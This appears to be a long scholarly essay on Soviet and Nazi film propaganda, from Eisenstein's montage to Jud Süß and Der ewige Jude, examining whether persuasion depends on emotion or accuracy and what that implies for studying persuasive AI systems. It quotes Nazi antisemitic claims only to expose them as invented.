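# Emotion and Accuracy in Mass Persuasion: Soviet and Nazi Film Propaganda and Persuasive AI Systems

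## The claim and what would count as evidence for it

Propaganda films are films that a state or party makes, or pays others to make, to win support and turn audiences against its chosen enemies. The Soviet Union and Nazi Germany both built up state film industries for this purpose. Their films praised leaders, workers and soldiers. They also directed hatred at an *out-group*, meaning people whom a message presents as outside the community it addresses. These were class enemies in Soviet films and, above all, Jews in German ones.

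Many people have drawn a general lesson from this record, that audiovisual persuasion works through the emotions and that it matters little whether the message is true. The film scholar Eric Rentschler wrote that the Nazis counted on film's "ability to mobilize emotions and immobilize minds", a phrase the historian Ulrike Weckel quotes while surveying the research in *Media and Their Users in Nazi Germany*. Albert Speer, Hitler's armaments minister, told the Nuremberg tribunal in 1946 that radio and loudspeaker had deprived eighty million people of independent thought, a claim that suited his defense. The philosopher Gary Jason (2013), in *Film and Propaganda*, holds that film is uniquely suited to propaganda among the arts. If the lesson is right, a chatbot that argues with voters or a system that generates campaign video could invent its facts without becoming less persuasive.

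The claim covers films that persuade in different ways, as two German films of 1940 show. *Jud Süß* is a costume melodrama with stars, built around a Jewish villain. *Der ewige Jude* ("The Eternal Jew") is presented as a documentary, with archive footage, historical statements and supposed statistics. Both are dishonest and present Jews as a danger to Germans. But *Jud Süß* works mainly through characters and plot, while *Der ewige Jude* makes many assertions that a viewer could in principle check. *Der ewige Jude* was also meant to disgust and frighten, so the difference is not simply that one film used emotion and the other information.

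### The two film industries

The Bolsheviks had practical reasons to want cinema. Much of the population could not read, and its people spoke many languages. The historian Richard Taylor explains in *The Bolsheviks, Propaganda and the Cinema* that a silent film could run in both Petrograd and Vladivostok, and that the centre could control it more easily than a touring theatre company. Lenin's government decreed the nationalisation of the industry on 27 August 1919. In *Tasks of the State Cinema in Russia* (1919), Anatoly Lunacharsky, the commissar responsible, wrote that taking over production, distribution and cinemas was only part of the job, and that the state had to foster a completely new spirit in film.

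Actual nationalisation lagged well behind the decree. In Ukraine the Bolsheviks held the main film cities for only five to eight months of 1919. Ivan Kozlenko, in *Notes on the Soviet Nationalisation of the Film Industry in Ukraine (1919-21)*, finds no systematic takeover there until 1920, and five Ukrainian cinemas were still on private leases in 1928. During the New Economic Policy, the partial return to markets between 1921 and 1928, the state could not finance all production and distribution alone, and its film organisations had to balance ideology against ticket sales. According to Brill's *Soviet Cinema Online*, a guide to the archival documents, the state body Sovkino censored screenplays from 1924 and held a monopoly on foreign imports. Control tightened from 1928–29, and in 1930 a new body, Soiuzkino, took over the studios, the distribution centres and part of the cinema network.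 The most famous Soviet propaganda film, Sergei Eisenstein's *Battleship Potemkin* (1925), was therefore made while state control was looser. Its hallmark is *montage*, editing that joins shots so that their sequence produces a meaning or feeling that no single shot has.

Tighter control did not bring more films. *Ninotchka's mistake* (Bordwell, 2018) summarises archival work by the film historian Maria Belodubrovskaya, which shows that the Soviet studios planned 95 films for 1936, produced 53 and released 34. In 1951 they released only nine, and cinemas showed old Tarzan movies instead.

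The Nazi government first took control of who could work in film and which scripts they could use, and dealt with ownership later. In July 1933 it set up the Reich Chamber of Film, which everyone working in the industry had to join. The chamber could refuse anyone it judged unreliable, and officials used this power above all against Jewish filmmakers, according to *The Reich Chamber of Film*, an article on the German reference site filmportal. The Film Law of 16 February 1934 put censorship under the Propaganda Ministry and required producers to submit screenplays in advance. It also attached tax breaks to ratings such as "politically valuable", which let the censors reward films as well as ban them, as *The 1934 Film Law* points out. In 1936 the regime replaced film criticism with "film observation", in which journalists could describe a film but not judge it.

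Then the state secretly bought the companies. Max Winkler, a financial agent working with the propaganda minister, Joseph Goebbels, acquired shares through front companies from the mid-1930s, and on 10 January 1942 the state merged its holdings into a single firm, UFI. Jason dates full nationalisation to 1937, but the economist Daniel Otto, quoted in *Covert Nationalization*, describes the industry as still in private hands that year, so 1942 is the safer date. The regime never nationalised the cinemas as a whole, but it regulated them closely and required them to show a short documentary and a newsreel before the main feature.

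Overt propaganda made up a small share of German features. *National-Socialist Propaganda Films* estimates about a tenth of more than 1,000, counting films that dealt directly with government measures or aggressively displayed the Nazi world-view, while Jason estimates about a sixth of some 1,150. That is roughly 100 to 190 films in twelve years. Scholars still disagree about the rest, which were mostly comedies, melodramas and musicals. Some find hidden ideology in them, and others think they served the regime by keeping people in a good mood. Neither fraction measures how much propaganda audiences saw, because the newsreel ran before the comedies too.

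### Taking the claim apart

In an invented case, a town is about to vote on whether to put a barrier at a railway crossing. Supporters show a two-minute film in which a father walks past the crossing to his daughter's grave. The film's only factual claim, given in a caption, is that a train killed her at the crossing last spring, and this is true. Opponents post every household a leaflet with twenty made-up figures on traffic, costs and accident rates, written in the flat prose of an engineer's report.

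The film relies on *emotional mobilisation*, which means moving people to support or act by arousing feelings such as sympathy, pride, fear or hatred. It makes one factual claim, which is true, so its *claim density* (the number of fact-checkable claims, true or false, in a message or conversation) is one and its *informational accuracy* (the share of its factual claims that are true) is 100 per cent. The leaflet makes twenty factual claims, all false, and has little emotional content. If the leaflet won more votes than the film, the more informational message would have been more persuasive even though its claims were false. A study that compares "emotional" with "factual" messages without checking the facts cannot separate the effect of making more claims from the effect of making true ones.

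Accuracy is an incomplete measure of honesty, because a propagandist can mislead with true statements by choosing which ones to make. *Whence Did German Propaganda Films Derive Their Power?* (Jason, 2016) reviews a history of Nazi film by Ian Garden, who calls this special pleading. A hard case for Garden is *Olympia* (1938), Leni Riefenstahl's film of the Berlin Games. He considers it a fairly accurate account that includes victories by "non-Aryan" athletes, yet the regime paid for it, and Goebbels rated it especially worthy, politically as well as artistically. So a finding that accurate messages persuade well would not by itself show that honest messages do.

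*Credibility* is how far the audience believes a source, whether or not the source tells the truth. In the summer of 1934 SS men killed the stormtrooper leader Ernst Röhm and more than a hundred others on the government's orders, and the German press and radio falsely reported that the victims had been planning a coup. The historian Janosch Steuwer studied about 140 diaries from the period and found that some writers made a point of trusting the news and others made a point of thinking for themselves. According to Weckel, none of them questioned the story of the coup. Thomas Mann, who was reading foreign newspapers in Zurich, never believed it.

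That case shows that the phrase "truth matters little" is ambiguous. It could mean that audiences do not care whether a message is true, or that they care but cannot check, in which case the appearance of truth may matter a great deal. The difference becomes visible when a lie is exposed, because exposure damages the propagandist's credibility and makes the next message less persuasive only if audiences care about the truth.

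A message may change an attitude or only strengthen one that the audience already holds, which is called *reinforcement*. Ian Kershaw argued in 1983 that Nazi propaganda worked best where it matched values that Germans already shared, such as hostility to the Marxist left and trust in a strong leader. He thought it failed almost completely to make people want a war that most of them feared. If emotional force were enough to persuade people, the results should not have varied so much by theme. But, as Weckel points out, Kershaw's argument does not rest on research into what audiences actually watched and read, or what they made of it.

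People's actions also don't always match their attitudes. In its first years, the Nazi regime had trouble getting Germans, including party members, to stop doing business with Jews when it was profitable. A frightened person, meanwhile, may salute without having changed their mind.

### What a persuasion effect is, and what it is not

Suppose the barrier's supporters recruit 2,000 residents, show the film to 1,000 of them chosen at random and show the rest nothing. A week later, 460 of the viewers and 400 of the others say they will vote for the barrier. The *persuasion effect* is the difference in attitude or behaviour between people exposed to a message and comparable people who were not, usually measured in percentage points. Here it is 46 minus 40, or 6 points, because about 40 per cent of the viewers would have said yes without the film. Chance differences between the groups also affect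 the result, and with groups of this size the true effect probably lies between about 2 and 10 points.

Now suppose the film plays at the local cinema instead and sells out every night, and 70 per cent of ticket buyers favour the barrier, compared with 40 per cent of everyone else. The 30-point gap may exist only because people who already wanted the barrier were keener to go. The film could sell out whether its effect on opinion was large, small or zero.

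Rising ticket sales don't show that Nazi films changed anyone's mind, because people may have gone to the cinema for other reasons. Germans bought about a billion cinema tickets in both 1943 and 1944. Weckel accepts rising sales as a sign that people enjoyed what they saw, but notes that wartime Germans had little else to spend money on. Historians disagree about what else explains the increase. Gerhard Stahr thinks people came for newsreel pictures of the front, while Joseph Garncarz credits better-funded feature films.

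A film's fame is also poor evidence that it persuaded people. Many critics consider *Triumph of the Will*, Riefenstahl's film of the 1934 Nazi Party rally, one of the most powerful propaganda films ever made. Millions of Germans saw it, but far fewer than saw the most successful propaganda features, and its later reputation is not evidence of what its German viewers believed before and after seeing it.

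A regime's popularity or survival also does not measure the effect of its propaganda. Soon after the elections of March 1933, Goebbels told representatives of the press, radio and film that they must win over the 48 per cent who had not voted for the new government. In November the Nazi list took 92 per cent of the vote, but it was the only list on the ballot. In Weckel's view, crediting the media with the rise confuses correlation with causation. The same mistake can occur in arguments about a single film. Garden judges that *Kolberg*, a 1945 epic about a town under siege, failed to rouse civilians to fight to the end. Jason finds this unpersuasive because the home front never collapsed. But bombs had hit most German cinemas by the time *Kolberg* appeared, and so few people were able to see the film that it can hardly have kept the home front going.

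### Kinds of evidence

Several kinds of evidence bear on the claim, and they answer different parts of it.

- Doctrine, speeches and ministry papers establish what propagandists were trying to do and what they believed about audiences. They cannot establish that it worked. Goebbels in particular wrote so many different things about propaganda that historians can find a line from him for almost any theory.
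- Audience records include diaries, letters and, for Germany, the *SD reports*, secret reports on public mood that the Security Service (Sicherheitsdienst) of the SS compiled. They show the range of reactions, including boredom and open disbelief. They do not show how common each reaction was, and Garden lists the SS reports among the misleading measures of a film's success.
- A *natural experiment* uses exposure that varied for reasons unrelated to the outcome, in place of random assignment by a researcher. Hills that block a radio signal from some villages and not others would be an example. Such studies can put a number on what propaganda did to votes or violence in real conditions. They seldom reveal which ingredient did the work, because the villages in range received the feeling and the claims together.
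- Controlled experiments with film can separate the ingredients. A researcher can keep the claims fixed and change the music, or keep the story and change the facts. The price is artificiality: a short clip, a willing participant and a questionnaire straight afterwards.
- Experiments with AI systems allow finer control still, since a researcher can instruct one system to argue with more facts or with more feeling, then check each claim it made. Accuracy becomes something to measure conversation by conversation.

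Soviet and Nazi audiences watched films in countries where the state had silenced most competing voices, and better study design will not remove this difference between the historical and modern evidence. Garden argues that a free press weakens propaganda because people can read critics, hear the other side and laugh at parodies. A small effect in a laboratory today is therefore compatible with a larger one in Germany in 1940, and a large effect in 1940 may have been due as much to the lack of a free press as to the films themselves.

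## What the propagandists thought film could do

The best-known Soviet statement about film is Lenin's remark that "of all the arts the most important for us is the cinema". The remark is hearsay, which Lunacharsky recalled from a conversation in February 1922. Richard Taylor (1981), in *Films Without Film*, advises caution because it later became politically useful. Lunacharsky took it to mean that Lenin valued art for its power to agitate, since images and a gripping plot can reach people who are not ready for abstract argument.

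Lenin wanted entertainment to attract audiences and separate films about real events to deliver the propaganda. In *Directives on the Film Business*, which he dictated in 1922 and a magazine printed in 1925, he asked for a fixed proportion of entertainment and propaganda films in every programme. The entertainment would bring in money, and the propaganda films would cover subjects such as British colonial policy in India and hunger in Berlin. He wanted old Marxists and writers to check the propaganda films, because there had been "many sad instances when propaganda with us defeated its own purpose". By Lunacharsky's account, Lenin also said that the new production should start with newsreel, and that if the newsreel was good, it didn't much matter if the cinema added some worthless picture to attract the public.

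Russian Marxists associated emotion with *agitation*, which they distinguished from *propaganda*. *The Bolsheviks, Propaganda and the Cinema* traces the distinction to Georgi Plekhanov, who wrote in 1892 that a propagandist presents many ideas to a few people while an agitator presents one or a few ideas to a mass of people. Lenin used unemployment as his example in *What Is to Be Done?*. The propagandist explains why capitalism produces crises and why society must become socialist. The agitator takes one glaring fact that the audience already knows, such as the death by starvation of an unemployed worker's family, and uses it to make people angry. Agitation therefore has a low claim density and a strong emotional charge, but Lenin's agitator doesn't make anything up, and the fact he uses is effective because the audience already accepts it.

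Silent film seemed well suited to agitation. One Soviet critic complained in 1924 that without words it could convey only extremely simple ideas. During the Civil War, film-makers made *agitki*, short films with a single message on a single subject. But in his 1919 essay on the tasks of state cinema, Lunacharsky wrote that film could both spread ideas and, with some poetry and pathos added, touch the emotions and so become "an apparatus of agitation".

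Taylor doubts that the distinction between agitation and propaganda helps much with the films of the 1920s. In *Battleship Potemkin*, he argues, the two are impossible to separate, and Plekhanov himself ended up defining each in terms of the other. This is a good reason not to classify whole films as one or the other, but a weaker reason to drop the distinction, because when a film contains both an argument and an appeal to anger, we can still ask which of them moved the audience.

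### Montage as a theory of the spectator

Film stock was so scarce after the revolution that Lev Kuleshov, who taught at the State Film School in Moscow, had his students rehearse "films without film". In the demonstration now named after him, he joined the same shot of an actor's expressionless face to shots of a bowl of soup, a dead woman and a little girl at play. His student Vsevolod Pudovkin reported that viewers admired the acting and saw the man brood over the soup, grieve for the woman and smile at the child.

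If Pudovkin was right, the viewers supplied the emotion and then attributed it to the actor. But the footage is lost, and no record survives of how many people watched or what they were asked, so the evidence is anecdotal. Kuleshov still concluded from his work on editing that montage was the foundation of film, and he opened his book *Iskusstvo kino* ("The Art of the Cinema") with a chapter on it. Montage appeals to propagandists because it can create false connections between genuine shots.

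Eisenstein, who came to film from the theatre, wanted to plan the audience's reactions in advance. His 1923 article on the "montage of attractions", translated in *The Film Sense* (1957), defines an attraction as any "aggressive moment" in a performance that a director can calculate to give the spectator an emotional shock. Attractions can be as different as a roll on the kettledrums, Romeo's soliloquy, and the gouging out of an eye at the Grand Guignol, the Paris horror theatre. The director then arranges the shocks in order. Eisenstein calls them the only means of making the "final ideological conclusion" perceptible.

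He also denied that a production could rest on a "true reflection of an epoch". Of all the doctrines here, this is the closest to a claim that truth matters little. Two years later, in *The Method of Making Workers Films*, Eisenstein (1925) applied the idea to cinema like a recipe, with a certain percentage of the material to hold attention and another to provoke anger.

The end of his first feature, *Strike* (1925), shows the method at its crudest. The published shot list alternates between soldiers firing on a fleeing crowd and a butcher killing a bull. A knife strikes, people roll down a slope, a soldier takes aim, and the bull's legs jerk in a pool of blood. Near the end, 1,500 bodies lie at the foot of a cliff, two skinned bulls' heads appear, and then the dead animal's eye fills the screen. Only the editing expresses the idea that the state slaughters workers like cattle.

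The scene horrified some viewers, and the censor in Crimea cut it, but it failed with workers. Eisenstein admitted that a steer's blood made them think of the processing plant next to the slaughterhouse, and he expected that peasants who killed their own livestock would feel nothing either. He concluded that a stimulus works only on an audience of the right class, and ideally of the right profession. The film-maker Dziga Vertov had also encountered an audience that knew more about animals than the propagandists did. According to Taylor, Vertov was travelling on a propaganda train during the Civil War when he heard peasants sniggering at the horses painted on the carriages, because the artists had shod them wrongly.

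### The Odessa Steps

*Battleship Potemkin*, which followed at the end of 1925, retells a naval mutiny of 1905. In its most famous sequence, soldiers march down a flight of steps in Odessa and shoot into a crowd of townspeople who have come out to support the sailors. Eisenstein didn't need slaughterhouse footage this time, because almost everything that stirs the viewer is part of the event itself.

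Eisenstein keeps changing the camera's distance from the action. According to the shot-by-shot account in Curator Magazine's *Seven Minutes that Shook the World*, a woman falls, nobody stops to help, and she struggles up again, all within three seconds. Then a seven-second shot takes in all 192 steps, with perhaps 150 to 200 people running ahead of the soldiers. The long shot shows the scale of the attack, while the closer one gives the viewer somebody to worry about. Soon afterwards, Eisenstein shows a single death in four shots, from different angles and partly out of order, so the viewer goes through it more than once.

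Then a young mother appears with a baby carriage. She tries to shield the child and the soldiers shoot her. Macmillan's *Montage in Battleship Potemkin and The Untouchables* describes how Eisenstein cuts between wide shots of the chaos and close-ups of the dying woman, the carriage teetering on the edge of a step and the soldiers' feet. The viewer can see what is about to happen but can't stop it. When the carriage goes over, Eisenstein adds shots of the crying baby and of horrified onlookers, whose faces mirror the viewer's helplessness. Near the end a Cossack slashes towards the camera, and the next shot shows a woman with a bloodied eye. The film doesn't show the blade landing, so the viewer has to connect the two shots, much as Kuleshov's viewers are supposed to have connected the face to the soup.

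The same editing creates sympathy for the victims and hatred of the soldiers. The film shows the victims' faces, children and injuries. The soldiers appear mostly as boots, backs and a row of rifles, and no shot suggests that any of them has doubts or a motive. When an attacker finally appears in close-up, he is striking toward the camera. Viewers have very little reason to see the soldiers as frightened conscripts.

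The massacre on the steps is an invention. Tsarist troops did kill many people in Odessa in June 1905, but mainly around the harbour. The sequence is false if the claim being checked is that soldiers massacred a crowd on these steps, but true if the claim is that the tsar's soldiers shot civilians in Odessa. Anyone who scores the accuracy of a persuasive message has to choose which claim to check, and the choice is especially awkward with a film, because the claims usually have to be inferred from images.

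### Feeling, repetition and the credible lie

According to Jason, Goebbels cited *Potemkin* as the finest propaganda film ever made. In a speech to the German film industry at the Hotel Kaiserhof in Berlin on 28 March 1933, he said it could make a Bolshevik of anyone without firm convictions. He wanted films as powerful for his own side. According to *Film in the National-Socialist State*, he also said in the speech that the regime would allow only art with deep roots in National Socialism. Nazi filmmakers could borrow from *Potemkin* quite directly. In *Ohm Krüger* (1941), a film about the Boer War, a woman in a British concentration camp complains about rotten meat, and when another prisoner calls the officer in charge a butcher, he shoots her. The film historian Erwin Leiser pointed out that this closely follows a key scene in *Potemkin*.

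Hitler had set out the general doctrine in *Mein Kampf* (1925). He thought that most people had limited intelligence and short attention spans and were extremely forgetful, so propagandists should appeal to their feelings, above all their resentments, and repeat a few one-sided points. Weckel notes that this was the standard mass psychology of the 1920s, and wonders what sympathetic readers of the book made of it, since they belonged to the masses themselves. Hitler did allow that educated people needed better reasoning. He also objected on practical grounds to one kind of falsehood. German propaganda in the First World War had made the enemy look ridiculous, he complained, so soldiers who then met a dangerous enemy felt swindled by their own side.

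Fritz Hippler later ran the Propaganda Ministry's film department and directed *Der ewige Jude*. In a 1937 statement that Deligiannis quotes in *Emotional strategies in Nazi propaganda films*, he wrote that film has a particularly forceful and lasting impact "because of its effect not on the intellect, but principally on the emotions". He also cited its effect on the visual sense, and claimed that film could influence society more lastingly than church, school, press or radio. He offered no evidence for these claims, which he used to argue that a responsible government must not give up control of film. A ministry official had good reasons to favor that control whether or not the psychology was right.

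Goebbels held that propaganda films worked best when they also entertained, presumably because people don't resist a message they don't notice. Lenin had been content to show a worthless film alongside the serious one, but Goebbels wanted the message in the film people had paid to see. Jason's example of such a film is *Robert und Bertram* (1939), a musical comedy about two lovable crooks whose victims are grotesquely stereotyped Jews.

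He did not think that feeling was enough, though. In his review of Ian Garden's history of Nazi film, Jason reports seven principles that Garden attributes to Goebbels:

- One central authority should direct all propaganda.
- It must attract attention and use a medium that people find interesting.
- It must be credible, which means true wherever feasible, and any lies should if possible be unprovable.
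- It should form part of a planned and well-timed campaign.
- It should repeat loaded phrases and labels continuously.
- It should not raise false hopes, but instil fear of defeat and solidarity in the struggle.
- It should focus the public's hatred on specific objects.

The list includes hatred and fear, but also a rule about accuracy. Goebbels preferred true statements because nobody could expose them as false, not because he valued honesty, and a lie that nobody could disprove offered much of the same protection. A costume drama like *Jud Süß* fits the rule well, since few cinemagoers in 1940 could check what had happened at the court of Württemberg two centuries before. A newsreel about a battle was riskier because soldiers wrote home, and the war news would severely test the rule. Still, the rule implies that Goebbels believed audiences cared about truth.

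The list is Garden's reconstruction. Elsewhere Goebbels said that every media product carried invisible propaganda, that propaganda worked best in small, unnoticed doses, and that the main thing was not to be boring. He also told broadcasters, in a claim likely to please them, that radio was the most important instrument for influencing the masses.

### Does film have a special power?

Jason thinks Hippler's conclusion was broadly right, but for different reasons. He argues that film is an observational medium. Viewers take in images passively and rarely evaluate them, and the images change too fast for anyone to follow a complex argument. Film also reaches children who cannot yet read critically, and it can hide a message inside a story. Most importantly, people tend to believe what they see, so someone who watches Bismarck explain on screen that a treaty with Russia will buy time for war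 is inclined to think it really happened that way.

He also proposes six criteria for judging whether an attempt at persuasion is ethical. He takes them from business ethics and applies most of them to Nazi films.

| Criterion | What it asks of the persuader | Film that Jason faults |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency of intention | Admit that you are trying to persuade | *Die große Liebe* (1942), a wartime romance |
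| Rationality of the audience | Address people who can weigh the message | *Hitlerjunge Quex* (1933), which targets young boys |
| Logicality of appeal | Avoid fallacies | *Ohm Krüger* (1941), for likening British camps to German ones |
| Avoidance of emotional manipulation | Don't attach irrelevant feelings to the product | None named |
| Truthfulness | Don't lie or misrepresent | *Pour le Mérite* (1938), for the myth that an unbeaten army was betrayed |
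| Legitimacy of the product | Sell something that is itself ethical | *Ich klage an* (1941), for promoting state killing of the sick |

Jason objects to irrelevant emotion, as when an advertiser uses models in bikinis to sell vodka. A film about a real death at a railway crossing would pass that test, because grief has some bearing on whether to build a barrier. Oddly, emotional manipulation is the only criterion for which he names no film. He also leaves it out when he uses the criteria to explain why film suits propaganda so well, relying instead on hidden intentions, uncritical viewers, bad logic and the look of reality. If he is right, a film persuades largely because it seems true, which is a different theory from Hippler's.

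The weak point is the assumption that viewers are passive. Jason cites no audience research to support it, and it doesn't fit the workers who were unmoved by the bull in *Strike*. Like Garden, he accepts that open criticism can break propaganda's hold on viewers, and he says that much remains to be explained. The six criteria also test only whether persuasion is ethical, so a film could fail all of them without changing anyone's mind.

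Jason and Garden disagree about how good the Nazis were at propaganda. Garden thinks they used it more effectively than the Allies did, but calls their mastery a myth and lists their mistakes. The regime had to ban more than thirty completed films. It misjudged how Germans would react to *Der ewige Jude* and how audiences in occupied countries would react to *My Life for Ireland*, a film about rebellion against a foreign power. Goebbels's interventions caused delays. Garden also thinks the studios relied too heavily on historical subjects. The ministry had to withdraw its anti-Soviet films when Hitler made his pact with Stalin in 1939, then bring them back in 1941.

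Jason replies that a master can make mistakes. He takes mastery to mean doing something far better than most others do it, and he holds that the Nazis used film propaganda more effectively than anyone else, including the Soviets. He is surely right about what the word means. But his ranking requires some measure of how much each country's films changed what people thought or did, and he has none. Garden counts the difficulty of measuring effects among the problems the regime could not avoid, and it is just as much a problem for anyone trying to judge who mastered film propaganda.

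### What doctrine can be evidence of

For about three decades after the war, historians of Nazi propaganda concentrated on the men who ran it, and therefore on the writings of Hitler and Goebbels. Weckel thinks this focus made the two look like the masters of mass persuasion they had dreamt of being. In her words, "documenting dreams of irresistible influence is not discovering evidence that the dreams came true". Goebbels wrote with posterity in mind and craved Hitler's approval, so he is an unreliable source on his own success.

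It seems that we cannot infer film's effects from the propagandists' doctrine, but their texts are still useful evidence, especially where they admit failure. Propagandists had good reason to exaggerate their successes and little reason to invent failures, so Lenin's complaint about propaganda that defeated its own purpose deserves more trust than Hippler's claim to outdo the church. Eisenstein's story about the bull deserves more trust for the same reason, although he did have a motive to tell it, since it illustrated his theory of class reactions.

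Historians can also use doctrine to judge whether propaganda succeeded. Kershaw needed to establish what Nazi propaganda was for before he could assess how effective it had been. He identified its main aims as preparing people for war and then keeping up their morale, which he could compare with what Germans are known to have thought.

The propagandists' actions towards their audiences are even more informative, and Weckel provides some of the best evidence. From the end of 1933, the Propaganda Ministry told broadcasters to offer more entertainment and make it lighter, because listeners who found a programme too political or too dull could switch off or find a foreign station. So officials who boasted in public of steering the masses were planning for people who might stop listening. The music was supposed to keep listeners relaxed and ready for Hitler's next speech. Weckel doubts that any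 programme could have done that, since people can always leave the radio playing in the background.

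## Nazi feature films and their audiences

Three antisemitic films that Goebbels had ordered reached German cinemas within five months in 1940. *Die Rothschilds*, a drama about the banking family, opened in July, *Jud Süß* in September and *Der ewige Jude* in November. By the older counts, *Jud Süß* sold about 20 million tickets and *Der ewige Jude* about one million. *Der ewige Jude* poses as a documentary, but its supposed facts are mostly false, and it is, if anything, more violently emotional than *Jud Süß*, which is a melodrama. The difference in ticket sales therefore doesn't show that German audiences wanted emotion rather than facts.

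### *Jud Süß*

*Jud Süß* opens with a title card claiming that its story is based on historical fact. In Württemberg in the 1730s, a new duke wants an opera house and a private guard, but his council won't pay for them. Joseph Süß Oppenheimer, a Jewish jeweller and moneylender from Frankfurt, lends him the money and collects road tolls in return, so food prices rise. When a blacksmith attacks Süß's carriage, the duke has the blacksmith hanged. At Süß's urging, the duke also lets Jews settle in Stuttgart. Later Süß has a young official called Faber tortured within earshot of Faber's wife, Dorothea, and rapes her as the condition for her husband's release. She drowns herself. When the duke dies, the citizens hang Süß in a cage and expel the Jews.

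The director, Veit Harlan, gives viewers a young couple to worry about and one man to blame for everything that happens to them. Jason (2017), in *Selling Genocide II*, argues that the film arouses hostile feelings that Jews are different, disgusting and dangerous. Harlan cast one actor, Werner Krauss, in several of the Jewish roles, and said he wanted to show that these characters grew from the same root. Jason also suggests, plausibly but without testimony from viewers, that the rising food prices would have reminded Germans of the hyperinflation of the early 1920s.

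The film makes few claims that anyone could check. The real Joseph Süß Oppenheimer advised the Duke of Württemberg on money, and after the duke's death his enemies defamed him and had him executed, as the document collection German History in Documents and Images explains. The film invents the story of Dorothea. In Lion Feuchtwanger's 1925 novel about Oppenheimer, the duke pursues Süß's daughter, who dies trying to escape him. The film reverses the roles by making the Jewish character the attacker.

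An advertisement in the Luftwaffe's magazine on 26 November 1940, reproduced in Bytwerk (2000), claimed that the film had drawn eight million viewers after two months. Jason gives a final figure of 20.3 million and calculates that up to 40 per cent of German adults saw it. His calculation assumes that every viewer was an adult who went only once, so the true share was lower.

An SD report of 28 November, quoted in Benz's *Der ewige Jude* (2010), described the film's reception. People talked mainly about the acting, and a message from Nuremberg called the portrayal of Jews "frighteningly genuine". The scenes that drew most attention were the rape and the arrival of the Jews in Stuttgart with their baggage. During the arrival scene, audience members shouted abuse on several occasions, and in Berlin some called for the expulsion of the last Jews from Germany. The actors whom cinemagoers praised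 for realism were not Jewish. The audience's anger seems to have depended on believing that the film showed something true, which is hard to reconcile with any theory that treats emotion and the appearance of truth as alternatives.

Stevens, however, argues in *I abject* that the film is emotionally committed to Süß, who has passion and energy, while Faber is a tedious snob. When Süß politely asks about a place to stay, Faber coldly tells him that Stuttgart has no hostels for Jews, and a close-up suggests that the remark hurts. The camera often adopts Süß's point of view, even as the cage carries him up to his death. Stevens finds this scene mournful, with snow falling and Süß begging for his life as Faber looks on with pious satisfaction.

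Stevens offers this as a reading of the film, not as a finding about audiences in 1940. He accepts that the film's immediate impact was "entirely reprehensible". Nobody pities Süß in the passages that Benz quotes from the SD, although anyone who did had good reason to keep quiet. A viewer could also have found Süß attractive and still left the cinema more afraid of Jews. Even so, Stevens shows how hard it is to be sure which feelings a story will produce. Jason sees a similar problem in *Die Rothschilds*, where English bankers humiliate the Jewish villain so persistently that some viewers may have taken his side. The regime withdrew that film and had it reworked.

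### *Der ewige Jude*

In October 1939, a month after the German army took the Polish city of Łódź, Goebbels sent Fritz Hippler there with half a dozen cameramen. The occupiers had closed the synagogues and banned ritual slaughter. According to Benz, Hippler persuaded the military authorities to reopen the main synagogue and allow slaughter for a single day so that he could film both. He later told a film magazine that he had not posed any pictures, but in the same interview he described choosing bearded men in caftans, having them shaved and putting them in European suits to show how Jews supposedly disguised themselves. The Germans created the Łódź ghetto and sealed some 160,000 people inside on 30 April 1940, but the film's commentary presents the ghetto as the way Jews like to live.

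Hippler wanted viewers to feel disgust and fear. The film compares the spread of Jews across Europe with the spread of rats, and cuts from swarming rats to crowded streets. Near the end, after a title warning sensitive viewers to look away, animals bleed to death while laughing men stand over them. Hippler told his composer to write dissonant, mocking music for the Jewish scenes, while Bach accompanies the "Aryan" ones. The slaughter was so gruesome that the film came out in two versions, and the ministry barred women and young people from the complete one.

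The film also has a far higher claim density than *Jud Süß*. During 23 shots of faces, most of them of unshaven men, the narrator gives the supposed Jewish share of various crimes in 1932: 34 per cent for the drug trade, 82 per cent for international gangs of thieves and 98 per cent for the traffic in girls. Benz points out that these numbers are invented, because no country's crime statistics sorted offenders this way and no worldwide statistics existed. But no cinemagoer could have checked them, and Goebbels is supposed to have recommended lies that nobody could disprove.

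Other material was genuine footage given a false meaning. According to the German film site's article *Der ewige Jude. Dokumentarfilm über das Weltjudentum*, Hippler used clips of actors to equate them with the murderers they had played. He also took scenes from a 1934 American film about the Rothschilds in which the family hides its money from a tax collector. Jason notes that in the original the tax falls only on Jews, which makes the family's behaviour look quite different.

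The SD claimed in a report of 20 January 1941 that *The Eternal Jew* had met high expectations and had been more convincing and memorable than many anti-Jewish writings. According to the report, viewers praised the maps and statistics and found the comparison of Jews with rats especially illuminating. Many apparently took the acted Rothschild scenes for reality, and Benz thinks the scholarly-looking family trees helped. A review in the Nazi Party's monthly for propagandists also promoted the film as evidence, promising "genuine material taken from real life" (translated in the German Propaganda Archive's *A Nazi review of "The Eternal Jew"*).

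The same SD report describes people walking out of the documentary. Some said they had already seen *Jud Süß* and had had enough of "Jewish filth". Others thought the feature film had made the case so well that nobody needed a documentary so soon afterwards. People told one another that women and younger men had fainted at the slaughter scenes, and attendance soon fell. "Politically active" people, by contrast, were grateful for the film.

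Viewers who liked *Der ewige Jude* liked it for its apparent information, and the people who stayed away complained of repetition and gore. Nobody in Benz's account complained that the film had too many figures and too little feeling. If the complaints are a fair guide, the film lost part of its audience because of its emotional force.

### How the SD gathered its reports

The SD had a network of informants, mostly unpaid volunteers with ordinary jobs, who passed on what they heard at work, in shops and on trains. Local and regional offices wrote this up, and an editorial staff in Berlin condensed their reports into a digest for ministers and party leaders. The SD did not draw samples or ask everyone the same question. When its editors wrote that people "repeatedly" or "often" said something, they may have been relying on three or thirty local reports.

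Weckel warns that the informants had limited contacts and their own agendas. People also watched what they said, because careless talk could lead to prison. The remark about having had enough of "Jewish filth," for example, may have come from a convinced antisemite who was bored with the subject, but it would also have been a very safe excuse for somebody who found *Der ewige Jude* hateful and wanted to leave. Benz adds that this was at least the reason people gave.

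Still, the SD had not made the films and did not have to defend them. The German embassy in Paris, by contrast, was reporting on its own work when it described an antisemitic exhibition of 1941–42, where visitors could see a French version of *Der ewige Jude*. It counted 250,623 visitors and claimed applause at every screening, but Benz found evidence in the files of difficulties with the public and the French authorities, and he distrusts the embassy's account. The SD was more willing to pass on bad news, and its informants even reported that audiences laughed at Göring in his opulent uniforms. Their accounts of walkouts and falling attendance therefore deserve more trust than their praise.

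### Why the two films do not isolate emotion

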